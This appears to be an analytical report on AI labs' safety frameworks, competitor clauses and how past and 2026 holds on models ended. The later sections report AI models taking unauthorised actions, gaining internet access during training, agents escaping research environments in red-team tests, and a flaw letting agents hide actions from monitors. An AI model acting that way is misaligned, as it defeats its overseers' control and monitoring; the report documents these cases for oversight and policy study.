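If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent requirement, but OpenAI does promise to remain more protective than the careless rival. Anthropic promises to match its competitors only if all of them are careful.

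Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the first promise and the approval rule, and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This statement of intent would be difficult to break, because Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it. Under the new definition in version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automated research.

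### Fixed and moving baselines

A rival's release can have some influence even under a framework without a competitor clause, depending on how the framework measures danger. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 does not move a shelved model out of High. OpenAI's competitor clause can loosen the safeguards required at High, but it does not change the threshold.

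Meta's framework bases its risk threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model no longer does so uniquely. The model might then fall below the threshold, so Meta would not need to relax a requirement or announce an exception.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks has no heading about rivals, but the passages it quotes show what several companies measure, and it records which ones set conditions for halting work:

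| Company | What the company measures | Could a rival's release change the result? | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with known biological or chemical weapons, compared with tools from 2021 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Added harm from chemical, biological and similar weapons, compared with a world without generative AI | No | Yes | Yes |
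| Meta | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Yes, if the rival's model enables it too | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | How much a model helps experts or people with some training to make such weapons | Unclear, as the quoted levels give no baseline date | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Numerical scores and other metrics | Not the score itself | Yes | No |

Like xAI, Amazon has conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. If either company stopped a training run out of caution, it would be doing more than its framework requires and could restart without breaking any published rule.

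A fixed baseline has its own weakness, because the company chooses the date. OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against what its researchers could do in 2024. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, questions that choice and argues that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI's models would already have been very close to the High threshold in April 2025. A fixed baseline does prevent a rival's release from making a model look safer on paper. Meta's approach arguably better measures what one more release changes, but it is open to the "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases add up.

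### What the law adds

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This framework contains no competitor clause. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI may not deploy it without further safeguards. Rivals could still influence the estimate of that risk, since OpenAI's listed sources for it include market analyses and lessons from other deployed models.

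The legal framework also covers much smaller disasters: those with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI might therefore decide that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, but still find that they created an unacceptable risk under the legal framework. Even if OpenAI used the clause in the Preparedness Framework, California law would still require it to follow the legal framework. OpenAI could amend the legal framework, but it promises to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

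The European code requires companies to define risk levels by what a model can do, according to the text METR quotes. A rival's release does not change what a model that a company has held back can do. But companies may also include risk estimates in these levels, which might leave some room for arguments based on which capabilities are already available.

Appendix 2.2 of the code also covers comparable models. OpenAI considers it unnecessary to update a Model Report, the document that records a model's risks and safeguards, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" under that appendix. This exemption concerns reporting, and OpenAI does not cite it as permission to lower safeguards. A company benefits from the exemption when its model is as safe as another, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause applies when a rival's model is poorly protected.

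### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's competitor clause may not last, because the company was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. Its legal framework, published in May 2026, described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that the company was still applying the framework on 7 August, when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

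OpenAI developed the replacement in stages. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that on 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning and was "working on a framework to codify these practices". By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage, and it required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

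It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause. The company has less reason to keep the current version than it had in 2025, because many of its new rules deal with models that escape or misbehave during training, where the clause fits worst. OpenAI could keep a narrower clause for misuse.

No company appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. In July 2026, Anthropic repeated that the situation it had changed its policy to address had not yet arisen. The safeguards OpenAI announced in August were stricter than the earlier ones, so they needed no exception. But the lack of a formal invocation is only weak evidence that rivals have had no influence, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can consider rivals' models without using the clause.

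### Is a written exception better than none?

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after the company published it. The obvious objection is that a company should not relax its precautions because someone else has been careless. Employees also learn from a written exception, before any rival acts, that the company might lift a hold. Those who want to keep the hold then have to argue against a procedure the company has already approved.

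In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, takes a more favourable view of the clause. He considers OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety and doesn't trust it to stay more protective than a rival. But he thinks a promise to admit the change and share supporting information is better than no promise, and that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Without an exception, a company under pressure might claim that weak safeguards met its standard, and outsiders would know less about the danger.

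This defence assumes that outsiders could recognise a quiet breach, and Stein-Perlman doubts that the framework is precise enough for that. Safeguards at the High level must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that they do. He also points out that the previous version promised independent audits, which OpenAI did not carry out. The 2025 version, he adds, provides for outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. A company could therefore accept weaker safeguards, declare them sufficient and never use the exception, so the clause is most likely to bind a company that already wants to be open.

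Mowshowitz objects to a broader change in the 2025 framework, which explicitly allows OpenAI to release highly capable models if it considers the safeguards adequate. Under the first version, OpenAI could not release a model while its risk remained high or continue training one while its risk remained critical. He calls the change a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments, although he accepts that the practical effect at the High level is mostly the same. He thinks OpenAI is "not tying its hands" against future pressure to release. If he is right, deleting the competitor clause would change little, because a company under competitive pressure could still lower its estimate of how much protection is enough.

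Anthropic's experience supports part of the case for exceptions. It had a pledge that applied regardless of what rivals did, and it replaced the pledge before the situation it feared had arisen. A rule without exceptions may therefore last only until the company expects it to become a disadvantage. But Anthropic published an explanation of the change and a record of the differences between versions. Even without a written exception, a company that cannot keep a promise can amend it publicly instead of breaking it quietly. An amendment is also more noticeable than the use of an exception, so a company may be more reluctant to make one.

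Conditional rules might discourage rivals from racing, as the threat of retaliation does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic hopes for a similar effect from its second promise, which gives careful competitors some assurance that it will be careful too. OpenAI's clause is less likely to discourage racing. OpenAI might respond to a rival's poorly protected model by lowering its own safeguards, but a developer that cares little about safety has no strong reason to fear that, except that it might lose customers when OpenAI releases sooner.

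## AI capabilities held back from 2019 to 2025

Most of the holds described here began before AI companies started publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, so the developers rarely had a written safety condition to meet or a clause about competitors to invoke. They explained their decisions in blog posts and interviews, and in two cases journalists obtained internal documents with more detail. In every case someone else released a similar capability, but the companies responded very differently.

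### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to release the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

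OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. It called the decision an experiment and gave no date for releasing the full model.

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time. It released a version with 355 million parameters, partly because many others could already train a model as capable. A version with 774 million followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a model as large as the full version.

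Several people who could have published a copy of GPT-2 chose not to. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would release his replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the large versions of their own model, GROVER. But two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-sized copy in late August. They had no previous experience with language models and reused much of GROVER's code. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that because so many others could do the same, releasing the model would mainly help people who wanted to detect machine-written text.

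OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). That was nearly nine months after the announcement and a little over two months after the Brown release. OpenAI had stated its plan before the Brown release, although the timing suggests a response to a rival. OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to release the full model "in a few months" unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. The Brown students mention that version in their own post, so they published later. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but gave its existing plan as the reason for going ahead.

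Copies by others still influenced OpenAI's reasoning. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the whole process, that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the model anyway. They also found little sign of misuse. People on the forums OpenAI monitored had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no code for doing so.

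OpenAI also assessed the full model's marginal risk against its own earlier releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release. The increase since May was more than four times as large, so releasing the model in stages had made the final increase look small.

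OpenAI never set firm safety conditions, so it is hard to say whether it had met them. In August it wrote that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate to be useful. In November its own detector reached about 95 per cent, which it considered too low for use without other evidence. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had said that partners' findings might change its plan, but it did not change the plan in response to these.

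Opinions about the hold differed at the time. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought the replications had made the hold pointless. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the work was easy to copy but thought the precedent might be useful. Some critics had dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is still unsure, though he leans towards thinking OpenAI was worried.

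Developers knew little about each other. Solaiman and colleagues say that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their replications, even though the effect of its decision depended on what those groups decided. A developer in that position can only guess at p(without us) in the marginal-risk rule.

### DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

Three years later, OpenAI again opened access to a model in stages, this time DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company gave access to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March 2022, then added 1,000 users a week from April. Google was more restrictive with its own image generator, Imagen. When it announced the model in May 2022, it published no code and offered no public demonstration, citing possible misuse and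 social biases in the training data.

OpenAI took its largest step on 20 July, promising in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) to invite a million people from its waiting list over the coming weeks. At the earlier rate of 1,000 a week, inviting that many would have taken about 19 years. Midjourney, a small competitor, had opened its own generator to the public a few days before.

Stability AI, a startup, released Stable Diffusion in August. It had also planned to offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later. But someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI published them itself the same month.

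On 28 September, about five weeks after that release, OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL·E 2. The press report *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022) quotes OpenAI crediting better safety systems and lessons from real-world use, and discusses the decision alongside the more accessible products of Midjourney and Stability AI. OpenAI had been slow to open access to the model because of concerns about misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022).

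More than 1.5 million people were already using DALL·E 2 by then, so OpenAI had ended most of the hold before Stable Diffusion appeared. The company had been widening access steadily, and it looks as though it would have finished doing so anyway. Competition may have brought the last step forward. Midjourney may also have influenced the jump in July, although a few days is very little time to prepare a paid product for a million people. OpenAI may have anticipated its competitors' releases.

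Delay had a commercial cost. A commenter quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought that DALL·E had no equal when it launched but had since "missed the boat". Google faced the same competitors but did not open Imagen to the general public in autumn 2022. Stable Diffusion's release was therefore not enough by itself to end a hold, at least at a company whose main business did not depend on generating images.

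### LaMDA and Bard

A chatbot threatened Google much more directly, because people could ask it questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. Google had presented its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but kept it from the public for the next year and a half, apart from a small trial of selected tasks in 2022. Its managers worried that the model would give false or offensive answers, and that such mistakes would harm Google's reputation more than a startup's.

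OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it reported on Google's internal plans to release AI products faster and to reconsider how much risk the company would accept in releasing them. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. At first only selected testers could use it. Google began admitting the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch.

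The timing suggests that a rival's release prompted Google to act, but the reports that Google reconsidered how much risk to accept are stronger evidence. It would not have needed to do so if it had just finished its safety work. The 2022 trial shows that Google was already moving towards some kind of release, but it had given no sign of planning a general chatbot within a few months.

This account depends on journalists' reports of internal discussions, because Google did not publicly present Bard as a reaction to ChatGPT. Google had not published a safety condition for LaMDA, so outsiders cannot measure how much its standard changed. Google had originally worried partly about its reputation, and ChatGPT may have eased that worry by showing that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes.

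### The first Claude

Anthropic held back Claude partly because it feared starting an arms race. This was an unusual reason because it concerned other companies' reactions more than users' behaviour. According to NDTV, Amodei also worried that a release would "not give us enough time to build these systems safely". ChatGPT's release removed the first worry because the race had already started, but it probably left Anthropic with less time for safety work.

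Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT and a week before Google opened Bard to the public. Anthropic's statement of 8 March and Amodei's later account both connect the release to what competitors had done. The timing alone would not establish that connection, because unrelated launches can easily coincide, as when OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude.

Amodei believes holding Claude back gained the world "a few months". The gain cannot have been longer than the time between the model's completion in 2022 and ChatGPT's launch that November. It also depends on whether Claude, from a little-known company, would have caused as strong a reaction as ChatGPT did. Amodei is more definite about the downside, which he says probably included losing the lead in consumer AI.

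He also recalls that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". If several companies were holding back similar systems, the first release effectively determined when the others released theirs. Google and Anthropic followed OpenAI within four months.

### Face recognition

Companies have kept some tools from the public for years after a rival began selling them. In 2011, Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company had built face recognition technology and withheld it because people might misuse it. Facebook also experimented with identifying strangers but did not release a tool for doing so. Clearview AI, a startup that became widely known in January 2020, collected photographs from the web and sold police forces a service that matched strangers' faces to those photographs.

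In 2021 Facebook shut down its site's facial recognition system and deleted more than a billion faceprints, the numerical descriptions it used to match faces. Digital Trends attributes the decision to criticism from privacy advocates and regulators.

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, returned to the idea in early 2025, when it began discussing face recognition for its smart glasses. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, wearers would be able to identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wanted the feature to set the glasses apart. Meta also hoped to maintain its lead in wearable technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026).

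Competition was therefore one of Meta's motives, but Meta was trying to offer something its competitors lacked. Clearview sells mainly to the police and does not compete with Meta for buyers of glasses. The available reporting also does not suggest that Meta was waiting for a safeguard. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* describes an internal memo in which Meta considered launching the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be busy with other issues. Meta also considered introducing the feature at a conference for blind people before offering it to everyone.

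In June 2026, WIRED found inactive code for facial recognition on Meta's smart glasses in a Meta app installed on more than 50 million phones. The system would have turned faces seen through the glasses into biometric signatures and compared them with a database on the user's phone, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

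In September, families in Illinois and California sued Meta, alleging that it had used their Facebook and Instagram photographs without permission to develop the system. Meta called the case meritless. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026), it said that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and that it had made no final decision. Meta announced new glasses on 23 September. Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026) describes features including an AI agent and additional privacy protections, but not face recognition.

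Meta has kept the feature from consumers for more than six years since Clearview became widely known, although it has done much of the work needed for a release. Meta reacted faster to public exposure than to Clearview's sales, withdrawing its code within a day.

### Voice Engine

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI was using it in products well before it announced the cloning feature. Willison (2024) notes in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that the model powered the voices in ChatGPT's mobile apps from September 2023. That November, OpenAI also began offering developers six preset voices based on recordings of professional actors. OpenAI held back only the ability for customers to copy a voice of their choice.

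On 29 March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described a small trial of Voice Engine with partners. The company was cautious about a wider release because people could misuse synthetic voices. In June, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) left open whether the company would ever release Voice Engine widely.

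Competitors such as ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since 2023, before OpenAI announced its hold. OpenAI could have cited the marginal-risk rule to justify releasing its own version, but it kept the restriction. A year later, its newer audio models still offered only preset voices, according to The Decoder, although OpenAI said it planned to allow custom ones.

OpenAI has since partly lifted the hold. It introduced custom voices for selected organisations and, on 10 September 2026, extended them to a new conversational model, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Any customer of its developer service can now create an invented voice by describing it in words. Only eligible customers can copy a real voice, and they must still apply through the sales team. They must supply a sample of the voice and a recording of the same speaker reading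 a fixed consent statement, and each organisation can have up to 20 such voices. In ChatGPT, users choose from preset voices, and Finance.ua's *OpenAI запустила GPT-Live* reports that the system has protections against imitating real people.

OpenAI separated invented voices from copied ones, so it could sell much of what customers wanted while limiting access to the more dangerous ability, copying. The consent recording addresses impersonation directly, but someone might be able to fake it by cloning the victim's voice with a less careful company's product. A rival's release could therefore weaken this safeguard even if it didn't make OpenAI more willing to drop it.

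### Which holds a rival ended

The table gives the answers for each case. Intervals run from the rival's release to the restart, or to October 2026 if the capability is still being held back.

| Capability | Reason for the hold | Rival's release | Restart | Interval | Did the developer cite a rival? | Had it met its safety conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Brown students' copy, August 2019 | 5 November 2019 | Just over two months | Partly, as it said others could replicate the model | It had set no firm conditions |
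| DALL·E 2 | Misuse | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 28 September 2022 | About five weeks | No | It said its safety systems had improved |
| Imagen | Misuse and biased data | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | No general release that autumn | None | No restart to explain | No restart to judge |
| LaMDA | False or offensive answers, reputation | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Bard: testers on 6 February 2023, public from 21 March | 68 and 111 days | Internally, according to press reports | No published conditions, and it reportedly accepted more risk |
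| Claude | Fear of starting a race | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 104 days | Yes | No published conditions |
| Face recognition at Meta | Privacy | Clearview AI, widely known from January 2020 | None | More than six years | No | No published conditions |
| Voice Engine | Impersonation | ElevenLabs, 2023 | Cloning for eligible customers only | More than three years | No | It now requires recorded consent |

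A rival's release clearly prompted Google to end its hold on LaMDA and Anthropic to end its hold on Claude. Claude is the better documented of the two because Anthropic made its own statements about it. The reports about Google are the only evidence in these cases that a company accepted more risk after a competitor's release. DALL·E 2 fits the pattern, but OpenAI had already admitted most of its users before Stable Diffusion came out. GPT-2 fits only in its timing. The possibility of copies influenced OpenAI throughout, but the company had announced its release plan before the Brown students published their copy. Imagen, face recognition and Voice Engine count against the idea that a rival's release normally ends a hold.

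ChatGPT caused both of the clear cases of a company resuming a shelved capability, so the two are not independent. It was also an exceptional rival product because it reached a huge number of people and threatened Google's main business. Stable Diffusion and ElevenLabs put much less pressure on the companies that were holding back similar tools. OpenAI could earn money from preset voices without selling voice cloning, and Meta could sell glasses without face recognition. In these cases, how much a company stood to lose by waiting was a better predictor of whether it resumed a shelved capability than a rival's release of something similar.

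## The holds of 2026 and what ended them

Before 2026, the holds that outlasted a rival's release mostly concerned features a company could do without. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back their most capable models, which were their main products, so each week of waiting cost them more. The table lists nine holds they disclosed from April through November. Most of those that have ended were short. When the companies explained why they resumed, they cited new safeguards and did not mention a rival's release.

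| Hold | Developer | Began | Ended | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos | Anthropic | February, announced 7 April | 9 June | Safeguards against cyberattacks, tried first on a less dangerous model |
| Staff access to a model for long tasks | OpenAI | Disclosed 20 July | Limited access later restored | New tests and safeguards |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI | After the July break-in at Hugging Face | After two weeks, by 18 August | Better isolation and monitoring |
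| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | By 18 August | 28 August | More evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs |
| Some training of unreleased models | Anthropic | After incidents reported in late July | After several weeks | Security work |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | OpenAI | 20 September | 1 October | Repair of weaknesses found in testing |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | September | Still held on 18 November | OpenAI's safety standards |
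| Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | November | Planned for January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Disclosed 30 November | No date given | Better detection of misuse |

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners on 7 April for defensive work only. The Decoder lists eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said it would introduce and refine the necessary safeguards with an upcoming, less risky Claude Opus model before making Mythos-class models broadly available. This was one of the year's clearer safety conditions, although it set out a sequence of steps without a standard that the safeguards had to meet.

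Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos, to the public. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the model's capabilities "exceed those of every model we've previously made generally available". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later explained the timing by saying that stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were in place by June. The release therefore followed the order Anthropic had announced, and as far as outsiders can tell, the company met its condition.

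The safeguards also caused problems. Within two days of the launch, Fortune reported that Anthropic was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests to the model. A company that ends a hold by adding restrictions may then be tempted to loosen them to keep customers who dislike them.

OpenAI released two competing models during the hold. Soon after the Mythos announcement, it gave selected users GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #164*, describes as less capable than Mythos but similarly restricted. On 23 April it released GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at cyberattacks, the marginal-risk rule would have favoured releasing Mythos at once, but Anthropic waited another 47 days. Competition may still have hurried the work on safeguards, since a company can assign more people to meeting a condition when waiting starts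 to hurt its business. Amodei does not mention any such pressure in his explanation of the June release.

In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned whether Anthropic behaved like a safety-minded company. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that he also said the delay gave many companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities.

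The delay he had in mind lasted about four months, from February to June, but safety probably accounts for only part of it. Anthropic would have spent some of that time testing anyway, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic kept the model from the public for 63 days after announcing it.

Anthropic ended the hold before every rival had caught up. It did not say until October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Waiting for that model would have added about four months to the hold.

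### The summer pauses

The next holds dealt with models that misbehaved inside the companies, where a rival's release barely changes the risk. OpenAI had already faced this problem on a small scale. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees' limited use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to design better tests. IT Brief UK reports that several weeks after limited access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. OpenAI had also relaxed them somewhat because the first version interrupted the model too often.

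The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to a much larger pause. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Jobs resumed as they met new isolation and monitoring requirements, and OpenAI moved its safety research to the new systems first. The company wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

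The end of the pause depended partly on this monitoring, whose reliability is uncertain. It relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Fortune (2026) noted that researchers, including some at Anthropic, had found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

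OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August the company was still gathering evidence of alignment from smaller runs, and it started the large one on 28 August. It had not said how much evidence it wanted, so outsiders cannot judge whether ten more days produced enough.

GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in early September, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August, it said it would eventually release the model. The release was therefore consistent with OpenAI's earlier policy, and the hold affected only the date.

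Competition could have influenced that date more than OpenAI's statements suggest, because the company appeared to be slowing down alone for most of August. One observer told Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it did not pause internally while others did. A few days later, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

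At the end of August, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Given those dates, the pause was probably under way while outsiders were asking why Anthropic would not pause. OpenAI resumed its largest run a few days before Anthropic's disclosure. If fear of Anthropic's progress contributed to that restart, OpenAI may have been reacting to a competitor that had also slowed down.

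Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria are harder to evade than a general promise to improve, because managers can see whether a team has met them, but Anthropic set the criteria and judged the results itself.

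### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second training pause began on 20 September, after a model in training got limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began (OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Some news agency reports date the incident to 2 September, but by OpenAI's count the pause began on the 20th.

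During the hold, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their actions.

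This is the best-documented restart of the year. OpenAI described what went wrong, how it tested the repairs and when it resumed. The restart can be explained without a competitor's release, since OpenAI had a concrete fault to repair and says it repaired it. But its claim about hidden routes doesn't rule out ones that are difficult to exploit or that the testing agents failed to find.

Outside reviewers could confirm only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but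 that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the restart the next day, 22 days after it had happened, so people who learned of it then could not have objected to the evidence before training resumed.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September. On 18 November it still cited GPT-6.1 as an example of a model it was holding back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The company had resumed training its frontier models within two weeks but had not released this one after about two months, perhaps because the repairs fixed the research systems while the model's own behaviour still fell short. OpenAI could keep developing later models while it held GPT-6.1 back, which makes such a hold much less disruptive than a pause in training.

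### Anthropic's holds in November

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that it will extend the delay if necessary. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, whereas the August and September pauses came just after a company discovered that its precautions were inadequate.

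Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one of them. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company put more staff on safety and monitoring, and found and removed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It was building new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft. Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones.

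Google was meanwhile releasing models quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents, a market very important to Anthropic. Anthropic could have cited this competition as a reason to restart. Instead, twelve days after Neon's release, it announced that it was waiting until January and might wait longer.

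This hold will be a better test of a rival's influence than most because Anthropic has recorded a planned date and a reason. Starting pretraining early, or starting in January with the security work unfinished, would suggest that competition influenced the decision. If pretraining starts in January with the work complete, the recorded plan will be enough to explain the timing, without reference to Google.

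A rival's caution may also have made the hold easier. RogerDearnaley argued in a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount in the autumn. He also thought Chinese companies were falling behind because American developers had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. On this view, a company that wants to avoid both recklessness and falling behind can pause most safely when its competitors are pausing too. The known dates only partly support the comparison. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, against at least 42 for Anthropic, although delays to OpenAI's largest run and to GPT-6.1 Astra may make up the difference.

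### Delays with other causes

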